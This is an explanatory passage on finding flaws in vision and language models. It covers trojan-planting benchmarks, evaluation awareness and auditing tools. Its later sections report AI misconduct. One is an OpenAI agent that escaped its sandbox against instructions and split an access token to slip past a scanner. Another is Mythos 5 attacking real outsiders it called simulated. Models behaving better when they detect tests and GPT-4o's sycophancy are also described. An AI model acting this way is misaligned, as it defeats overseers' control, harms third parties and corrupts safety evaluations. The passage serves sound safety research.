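| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

Grouping made a large difference. Without it, training on individual generated errors raised accuracy on the groups to only 58.3% for the digits and 65.4% for the house numbers. For traffic signs, the test error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, an increase of more than three-quarters, though Slack and colleagues call the effects on test accuracy minor. Accuracy on the groups after training was also measured on newly generated pictures of the same kind, so it doesn't show that the classifier improved on real photographs of the signs it had confused.

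Some of the generated pictures may not be clear failures. Workers agreed with the majority label less often on pictures from the error groups than on other generated pictures (67% against 83% for house numbers). Defuse requires a training set, a generator trained on it and people to label the generated pictures. It can find new variations on the training pictures, but not an object that those pictures never contained.

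### Searching with text

A text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description, can produce a far wider range of images than a generator trained on one dataset. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used a text-to-image model to test a ResNet-50. They generated plain pictures of a class, kept those that the network misclassified and had a captioning model describe them. They then generated new pictures from the captions to see whether the described detail made the error more common.

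| Class and added description | Wrong answer | Error rate without the description | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

This procedure tests its own descriptions, whereas SNAFUE leaves that testing to a person. It also works without access to the network's weights. But finding rare errors by sampling requires many images. The researchers generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to get 20 that the network classified as snow leopards.

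The evidence from real photographs is weak. Among 30 pictures from Google Image Search for each query, the number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two when the search specified a flower, and the number of crayfish classified as fences rose from zero to four when it specified a net. If the flower and net made no difference, both bee errors would fall in the flower group about one time in four, and all four fence errors would fall in the net group about one time in 18. A second image generator gave stronger evidence for the flower's effect, with nine of 30 flies on flowers classified as bees and none of 30 ordinary flies.

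Error rates on generated images also can't be used to estimate error rates in deployment. The network failed on 8% of ImageNet's real test photographs of flies but only 0.48% of the generated ones, probably because the generator produces unusually typical flies. The generator can also produce rare variants too often. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9% of the generated crayfish were.

The developer has to supply class names, an image generator and a captioning model, and the search will miss anything the generator rarely produces or the captioning model leaves out. For example, Wiles and colleagues report that the network misclassified Persian cats in snow as snow leopards five times as often as Persian cats on a green background, but the automatic search didn't find this.

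### Searching billions of web pictures

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for real photographs that make vision-language models report an object that isn't there. They asked, for example, "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and searched for pictures without a leopard that got the answer "yes". As in SNAFUE, the main version of the search first makes synthetic pictures and then looks for similar natural ones. It adjusts the input to an image generator to

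minimise −log P("yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object)).

The second term, which comes from a separate object detector, stops the generator from drawing a leopard. The program then retrieves similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a web-scale collection, and keeps those for which the model outputs "yes" and the detector finds nothing. It then retrieves the neighbours of each picture it kept to check whether the error is part of a pattern.

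A simpler version skips the optimisation and searches with text written by a language model. Together, the two versions produced more than 19,000 groups and 950,000 pictures for three models and 380 objects. The text queries mostly exposed predictable errors, such as detecting a dam in pictures of waterfalls. The optimised queries also exposed errors a person would be unlikely to guess, such as one model detecting dams in pictures of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. People checked 3,800 pictures from the optimised search on PaliGemma, one of the three models, and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

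These unedited photographs are closer to what users might submit than a picture with a cat pasted onto an envelope. But some of the errors depend on the wording of the question. PaliGemma answered "yes" for 72% of its pictures on average across eleven wordings, but for only 31% when the question resembled one from its training. The errors were also partly specific to each model, and only about 11% of the pictures fooled Llama 3.2-VL, which was not used in the search. All these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

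DASH needs a list of object names, a detector, a language model and a searchable collection of pictures. Its main search looks only for false "yes" answers, so it won't find errors in counting or in the positions of objects. It also misses errors that the detector shares with the model. If both report a leopard in a picture of beads, for example, DASH discards the picture. A second system that makes the same errors as the model would not catch them after deployment either.

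Some newer searches cover more kinds of error. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to find a model's failures automatically. The questions become more complex during training and focus more on fine visual details and combinations of skills. The developer still chooses the pictures, so the search can't expose failures on kinds of picture missing from that collection.

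*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which describes the development of small vision-language models, starts with a list of suspected weaknesses. After each round of testing, a larger "teacher" model groups the new failures and revises the list. Over several rounds, the teacher rewrote every original entry and added new ones, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic. The initial list therefore restricts this search less than a fixed list of phrases restricts Domino. But the developers rely on models to judge open-ended answers and sort the failures, so an error that those models accept as correct may never reach the list.

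## Do these tools help people find flaws?

SNAFUE's pictures for the redbone and the vizsla left several possible causes of the error, including green grass. The tools are hard to test on errors like this because nobody knows the true cause, so nobody can mark a person's explanation right or wrong. If nine people in ten name the grass, the tool may have helped them find the flaw or misled them. Pasting grass into other pictures would test that guess, but it wouldn't show how often people who use the tool miss the real cause.

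Researchers can test whether these tools help people find flaws by planting the flaws themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues put trojans into an ImageNet network, used nine tools to make pictures, and asked people to pick out the triggers from the pictures. They knew every trigger, so they could grade the answers.

### Twelve planted trojans

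The researchers planted twelve trojans of three kinds in an existing ResNet-50. They altered or relabelled a small share of the pictures in the ImageNet training set, then trained the network for two more passes through the set.

| Kind of trojan | Triggers and the wrong answers they cause | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star → orangutan; strawberry → goose | 92% to 98% |
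| Style | Jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans → ruler; wood grain → capuchin | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 31% to 43% |

A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted anywhere in a photograph. A style trojan responds when a program redraws the whole photograph in the colours and textures of something else, such as jellybeans. A natural-feature trojan responds to something already in the photograph, such as a fork. To create that one, the researchers used a detector to find training photographs that contained a fork and relabelled them "cicada", without altering any pixels. Half of the patch and style trojans apply to only one source class. For example, the green star should make the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should not change its labels for other objects. These trojans imitate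 failures that depend on a combination of features, like the cow on the beach.

The trojans lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points. A developer who received only the finished network would see a fairly ordinary score and have nothing to compare it with. A single trojan can lower accuracy by less. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports clean accuracies of 71.3% to 71.7% for ImageNet networks with one trojan, compared with 72.4% for the network without one, although the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time.

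Seven of the nine tools came from earlier work. Three of these were the pixel-level adversarial patch, the feature-level attack and TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct triggers. The other four were versions of feature visualisation, which generates a picture that activates a chosen unit of the network as strongly as possible. The unit is either the output for a class or a neuron in an inner layer, and the picture is either built from waves (Fourier) or drawn by a small auxiliary network (CPPN). The two new tools were SNAFUE and a variant of the feature-level attack that retrains the image generator so it can produce many different patches.

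For each trojan, every tool made 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective. A thousand people took part in ten surveys, 100 in each. Nine surveys covered one tool each, and the tenth showed the pictures from all nine. Participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average for each kind of trojan over its four triggers.

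| Pictures shown | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator variant | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| CPPN visualisation of the target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-level adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| CPPN visualisation of inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
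| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier visualisation, average of two versions | 11% | 16% | 9% | 12% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The feature-level attack did best of the single tools. Its lead over the pixel-level patch came from the natural-feature trojans, while the two were about level on the patch trojans. One would expect this pattern from a generator trained on photographs. The result is encouraging because the researchers think natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic of the three kinds. But twelve trojans are a small sample of possible flaws. If we treat them as a random sample, the attack's overall lead of 17 points over the pixel-level patch has a standard error of about 12 points, so the tools could well have ranked differently on another twelve.

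No tool was generally effective on the style trojans. TABOR's 27% came mostly from the jellybeans (45%), the elephant skin (32%) and the jaguar (28%). The researchers had adjusted TABOR to change the whole picture when the trojan was a style.

Some scores were far below chance. The feature-level attack helped 98% of its participants recognise the fork, but only 1% recognised it from the generator variant's pictures. If those 100 participants had guessed at random, about 12 would have been correct, and the chance of one or none being correct is about 1 in 40,000. The pictures must have looked more like one of the wrong answers, which makes them worse for a developer than meaningless pictures.

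Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together because different tools work on different trojans. Choosing the best tool for each trojan in hindsight would have given an average recognition rate of about 72%. But people who saw all nine sets of pictures averaged only 49%, too close to the best single tool's rate for the difference to mean much. When TABOR's pictures of the jellybean trojan were shown with the other eight sets, the share of people who recognised it fell from 45% to 7%. Developers also can't tell from the pictures which set to trust.

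The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool, so people still did better. A newer vision-language model might do better than CLIP, which dates from 2021.

### Maps of the pixels that matter

Researchers have also developed many saliency methods, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer on a particular picture. Several start from the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each pixel. Another, called occlusion, covers one region at a time and records how much the score falls. All of them need a picture to explain, so they can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the developer's pictures. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained the patch triggers.

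They used 100 pictures and two networks, and calculated the correlation between each method's map and the true position of the patch. For comparison, they ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It doesn't use the network, so it would draw the same map whether or not the network had a trojan.

Only occlusion consistently beat it. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average, and the paper reports no such advantage for the remaining ten. Occlusion is also known to struggle with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

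The correlation is a strict measure, because a map that marked only the smiley's eyes would score badly even though a person might learn a lot from it. On the benchmark's website, the researchers accept that the result doesn't prove the methods useless. But the patches were conspicuous, covering about 8% of each picture, and a developer has little reason to trust a method to find subtler flaws if it can't outdo an edge detector on these. *DiG-IN* (2024), by another group, describes mixed success in earlier attempts to detect spurious features with saliency methods.

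### The 2024 competition

In September 2023, the benchmark's creators invited other teams to beat the 49% record within six months. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each team had to submit ten pictures or captions for each trojan, and 100 contractors would then take the multiple-choice test. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four leading entries. A team led by Yun set the new record by modifying the generator variant.

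The organisers had planted four more natural-feature trojans without revealing the triggers. Teams could use any method to find them but had only one guess for each.

| Secret trigger and wrong answer | How often the trigger works | Entries that named it | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot → drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair → coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
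| Potted plant → punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, a researcher at Oxford, identified all four. The entry that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon. For the punching bag, it guessed boxing gloves. The network may well associate the two, since they often appear together in photographs, but it would have learned that association from ordinary data, and it wasn't the planted flaw. A developer could likewise find a harmless association before the dangerous one.

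These results are stronger than the survey's in one way, because the teams had no list of options. Fifteen right guesses out of twenty can't be luck when the trigger could have been almost any everyday object. But the teams were specialists, mostly using tools they had built themselves, and they knew there was a natural-feature trojan to find.

### How the two most successful entries worked

Nicolson's method, described by Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, doesn't generate pictures. It estimates how sensitive a class is to any concept that a person can type. CLIP turns the concept c into an embedding, and a trained linear map h converts this into a direction v = h(CLIP(c)) in the network's own activations. The sensitivity of class k is

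S = wₖ · v,

where wₖ contains the weights that connect the penultimate layer to the output for class k. If S is large and positive, moving the activations slightly towards "spoon" raises the score for "lawn mower". Once the map h exists, the calculation needs no pictures of spoons, so a person can try a new idea as soon as they think of it.

To find the trojans automatically, Nicolson measured how sensitive the trojaned network and an ordinary ImageNet network were to each concept, then ranked the concepts by the difference. Without this comparison, the list would contain mostly grass and garden tools.

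Yun's team used a similar comparison. A trojan can make a network confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger. For example, a trojan that makes the network label images containing a spoon as lawn mowers might also lead it to confuse ladles with lawn mowers. The team looked for confusions that the trojaned network made and a clean one didn't, and used them to choose among the generated patches.

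Both entries that found every secret trojan relied on a clean network. A developer who suspects that somebody has tampered with a public network could compare it with the original, but a developer looking for natural flaws seldom has a version without them. Another network trained on the same pictures would be a poor substitute because it would probably have learned many of the same shortcuts, which the comparison would not reveal.

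One result in TextCAVs depends less on this comparison. Nicolson and his co-authors took a large collection of chest X-rays and removed from the training set every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device, so a network could use the device as a shortcut for identifying the condition. The researchers trained a network on these X-rays and ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how sensitive the network was to each one. Of the top 50 sentences for collapsed lung, 44 mentioned support devices and only two described the condition.

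A count of 44 out of 50 would look suspicious even without another network for comparison. But the count for the standard network, which was trained on the full data, was 13, and a developer who saw that might not know whether to worry. The ordinary test would have been misleading here, because on a test set with the same bias, the flawed network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.81, higher than the standard network's 0.73 on the full test set. The flawed network's AUC on the full test set was 0.68.

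### Readable pictures of the wrong thing

Moore and Shriver, whose team came second, tried to make the pictures as easy to interpret as possible. Their method, FEUD, optimises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then has an image generator redraw it to fit the description. The competition report calls its images the most realistic of the four.

The captions published by Moore and Shriver show that FEUD can both help and mislead. It described the clownfish, the fork and the donuts correctly, but its captions for all four styles were wrong, though just as fluent. For the elephant-skin style, which makes the network answer "ice cream", it wrote "there is a plate of food with a banana and a banana on it". For the wood grain, it described birds on a branch. In *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, an interview published by Carnegie Mellon University,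 Shriver called the method "still very experimental".

Tagade and Rumbelow, who came fourth, had the opposite worry, that pictures might look sensible but not represent what the network has learned, so they optimised pixels directly and used few constraints. Their method was less helpful in the survey but still identified three of the four secret trojans.

The competition's organisers predicted in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that tools with strong constraints on their pictures would do well, because people could recognise every planted trigger. Such triggers favour tools that draw recognisable objects. If a natural flaw depends on a pattern with no name, like many of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, the same constraints could produce a clear picture of something irrelevant.

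Feature visualisations can mislead people even without such constraints. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by altering networks so that the visualisations displayed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled natural images. One method adds a circuit that recognises inputs that look like visualisations and processes them differently. They also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. Visualisations can mislead because they show roughly where a unit's response peaks, and people can infer little about a complicated function's other values from its peak.

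*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared the output of visualisation methods on normal networks and on networks trained to behave abnormally, for instance by planting a trojan. The methods could detect drastic abnormalities but struggled with subtle ones, and they often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour. This agrees with the survey, in which the best form of feature visualisation helped 37% of participants and the worst did no better than guessing.

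### Are planted trojans easier to find than natural flaws?

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the wrong answer, which may make the trojan much easier to find than a natural flaw. The results give some reason to doubt that the strength of the association matters so much. The natural-feature triggers were the weakest, but the best tools found them most often, and four of the five competition entries identified the chair trigger, which worked only 17.6% of the time. This comparison between kinds of trigger is imperfect, though, because the survey described the natural features in words and showed pictures of the other triggers.

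Choosing from a list also made the survey easier for people. Someone who sees a vague yellow disc can pick a smiley from eight options without being able to name it unprompted, but a real developer has no list to choose from.

The tools also had help, because they were given each trojan's target class and, if it had one, its source class. To look for an unknown flaw in an ImageNet network, a developer would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 target classes, or for all 999,000 pairs of source and target classes if the flaw affects only one source class. This would take a lot of computation, and people would have to look through the results.

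False alarms would then become a serious problem, and the survey couldn't measure them because every question had a planted trigger. *DISTIL* (2025) warns that methods for reconstructing triggers can mistake ordinary adversarial perturbations for trojans, and so flag clean networks. Suppose a tool finds a real flaw in 80% of the classes that have one and wrongly suggests a flaw in 10% of the others. If 10 of the 1,000 classes have a flaw, the tool will report 8 real flaws and 99 false ones.

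Other competitions have tested different parts of the task. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest to reconstruct the triggers in forecasting networks. According to that paper, early rounds of TrojAI, a series run by the US standards agency NIST, mainly tested whether entrants could tell if a network had a trojan. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) notes that few researchers had studied trojans designed to be hard to detect. Casper and colleagues deliberately used visible triggers because they wanted to test tools meant for people, so their results provide little evidence of how well the tools would work against an attacker who is trying to hide.

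### From findings to decisions

A tool that helps survey participants identify a trigger may not help anyone build a safer network. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (May 2026) argue that research on explaining networks has grown quickly but had little practical effect. They think the field lacks suitable standards for success more than it lacks methods. They want researchers to judge an explanation by whether it leads people to make a useful decision they would not have made otherwise, and to compare it with simpler ways of reaching the same goal.

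Researchers have reported some successes with these tools. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a network's answers, to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In 2025, Agia and others used them to discard harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are a fairly small part of the literature. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were criticised by at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

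By this standard, the trojan benchmark is a partial success. It produces specific findings, such as that a fork in an image makes the network label it a cicada, and it compares many tools on the same task. But no one in the survey or the competition had to repair the network, or show that a developer with these tools would find more flaws than one who spent the same time looking through the network's errors.

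Most of these tools also require access to the network's weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that outside researchers therefore can't use these tools on many of the most capable models, whose developers keep the weights private.

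## Does the same argument hold for large language models?

Most of the capable models whose weights outsiders can't inspect are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Testing has the same statistical limits for text as for photographs, so a few thousand harmless test conversations can't rule out rare failures. Language models also learn shortcuts, as BERT did with the word "not", and attackers can plant trojans in them.

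Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. A photograph of a cat has one right label, but a request for advice about a family quarrel has many good answers, and people disagree about which they are. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default behaviour can't suit all their preferences. Testers therefore have to grade answers with a written standard, a second model or users' ratings, and any of these can be systematically biased.

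The inputs are also more varied. A user can type anything, attach a document and return to the subject forty messages later. Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's earlier actions affect what it reads next, so two agents that start with the same task can soon receive quite different inputs. Developers can't collect those inputs in advance the way they collect photographs.

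The test questions may also have leaked into the training data, because much of that data comes from the web, where many tests appear along with their answers. If a model has a true accuracy of a and has memorised the leaked answers to a share c of the questions, it will score c + (1 − c)a. With a true accuracy of 60% and a quarter of the questions leaked, it would score 70%. Adding more questions from the same source wouldn't correct this, because the same share would probably have leaked.

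### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. Sycophancy here means trying to please users at the expense of good advice. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

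The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could clearly see that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, and asked experienced staff to talk to the model. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results on the questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly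 flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company decided to trust the positive results over the testers' unease.

A larger trial would probably not have changed the decision. The trial already used real users asking their own questions, so there was little distribution shift between the trial and the release. The problem was relying on user ratings, since people often rate an answer highly when it agrees with them.

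OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. In what it calls an early assessment, it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, both the training and the trial favoured agreeable answers, much as a hospital's training and test X-rays can share the same irrelevant marking. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI doesn't establish how much each one contributed.

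This is one incident, described by the company responsible for it, but it is unusually direct evidence that good test results don't establish safety. OpenAI had good results when it started releasing the model, and began withdrawing it four days later.

### Accuracy and harm in medical answers

OpenAI had no measure of the behaviour that went wrong. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and harm in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. For each question, a radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these options counts as a high-risk error, and as dangerous overconfidence if the model also answers consistently when asked the same question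 repeatedly.

The researchers varied the text that the models received with each question. Some of it came from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The last column of the table is the high-risk error rate divided by the overall error rate.

| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
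| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| The same explanation with one distracting sentence added | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Radiopaedia passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search of Radiopaedia | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |

Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but increased high-risk errors by about a third. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that increase. However, wrong answers of all kinds rose by about a quarter, so most of the added risk came from the model making more mistakes rather than more serious ones. The differences are small, at roughly three questions in 200 for accuracy and two in 200 for high-risk errors. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, and Wind and colleagues describe the added sentence as a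 mild stress test.

The two kinds of search are a better example of accuracy and safety diverging. The multi-step search was more accurate than the single search, but it produced slightly more high-risk errors and noticeably more dangerous overconfidence. A hospital that chose the more accurate search would have got more of both problems. But the increase in high-risk errors is only about one question in 200, so another set of questions could reverse it.

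High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. With no extra text, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. A second model would therefore often make the same mistake as the first. Wind and colleagues also tried majority votes among three models, but on average these made no fewer high-risk errors than the best model in each group.

These were multiple-choice text questions, and the researchers could run the models themselves. Doctors who use a chatbot ask open-ended questions, and nobody has marked the dangerous answers beforehand.

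### Tasks that run for hours

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one step, while an agent may take thousands to complete a task. Suppose an agent does something unauthorised on average once in every 10,000 steps, independently of what came before. A test task of 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of including such an action, and a real task of 1,000 steps has a chance of nearly 10%. A developer could run hundreds of short tests without seeing an unauthorised action.

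In practice, the steps aren't independent, because some behaviour appears only after the agent has failed for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When some OpenAI staff used the model under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

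In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Under the contest's rules, entrants were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, but after about an hour it found a weakness and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

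In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. It wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

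OpenAI doesn't list what its earlier evaluations covered, and says only that tests meant for models with shorter tasks may miss such behaviour. For example, a test that stopped after half an hour would have ended before the model escaped from the sandbox. A test that checked one action at a time could have passed each step in rebuilding the token, even though the full sequence got past the scanner.

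OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. As with Uber's revised software, the replays tested the repair on situations the developers already knew about.

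### Models that recognise a test

An image classifier applies the same rule to a photograph whether or not the photograph is in a test set, but a language model can detect signs in the text that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the effect is like that of a trojan triggered by the absence of any sign of a test, except that nobody has to plant it.

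A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, but recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. If the remaining tests resemble real use, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

r(1 − q).

When q is 0.9, 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper limit on r from the rule of three rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, clean results put no upper limit on r, however many there are.

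*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if a conversation or agent task came from a test or from real use. It used 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether the exchange served a real need. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

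Part of this performance could come from cues that have little to do with testing. Agent tasks made up 44% of the real records but only 24% of the test records. A rule that labelled every agent task as real and every chat as a test would have an AUC of about 0.60 on the full collection. Li and colleagues found that scores also depended on which model had written the answers in the real records. This accounted for 11% of the variation in scores in one experiment, and every model rated the records written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A different mixture of real records could therefore change which model appears best at recognising tests.

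These results also measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted. They assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested, and they did not measure whether this recognition changes how the models act.

Researchers can look for unprompted recognition of a test by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this gives only a lower limit on how often this happens, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In that paper's own tests, models rarely mentioned being tested. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one leading model mentioned it so often that an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable and declined to give a verdict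 on the model. The paper also found that the open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use in at least some of their inner layers.

The habit may be difficult to train away. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research describes an experiment in which his team filtered a model's training data to remove examples that mentioned testing. The model still came to mention testing more often during a short training run. He takes this as a sign that the problem isn't due to one company's carelessness.

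### Better behaviour or better detection?

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in July 2026. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by people unconnected to the test. The model had written that these people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated tasks to measure how often eight models would do something similar (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The table shows how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

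| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. But they also raised the possibility that the task was a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better values, since better recognition of the test could also explain it.

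Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites work by Anthropic in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning that it was in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave when a scenario offered the opportunity.

Other evidence is less clear. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that made an automated set of tests more realistic. For Claude models, the median reduction in test recognition was 47.3%, yet most of the models tested misbehaved about as often as before. Recognition may still have affected behaviour, because the changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. This would lower the rate of misbehaviour and could have hidden an increase caused by the greater realism.

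A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may attack a target that it believes is fake but would leave alone in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is difficult to interpret. But in July, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated.

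They also found that a model's answers about its conduct can be misleading. They recreated the July incident with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 could have scored well for judgement on a test consisting only of questions, even though it didn't apply that judgement when it acted.

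### Letting another model search for failures

Gradient-based searches for adversarial prompts tend to produce meaningless strings, which are about as informative to a person as pixel noise. A developer can instead search with a second language model, which writes its attempts in ordinary language.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that works this way and does not require the weights of the target, the model being tested. A researcher writes a few sentences, called a seed instruction, about a situation to explore, such as a user who believes that a doctor is poisoning them. A model called the auditor then plays the user, invents the tools and documents for the situation, and talks to the target. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user,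 so that researchers know which transcripts to read first.

Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. As with ImageNet-A, the resulting scores can't be used to estimate how often a model fails in deployment. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. In later auditing work, it warns that even these comparisons can mislead, since a model may have a low score only because nobody found the version of the situation that would make it fail.

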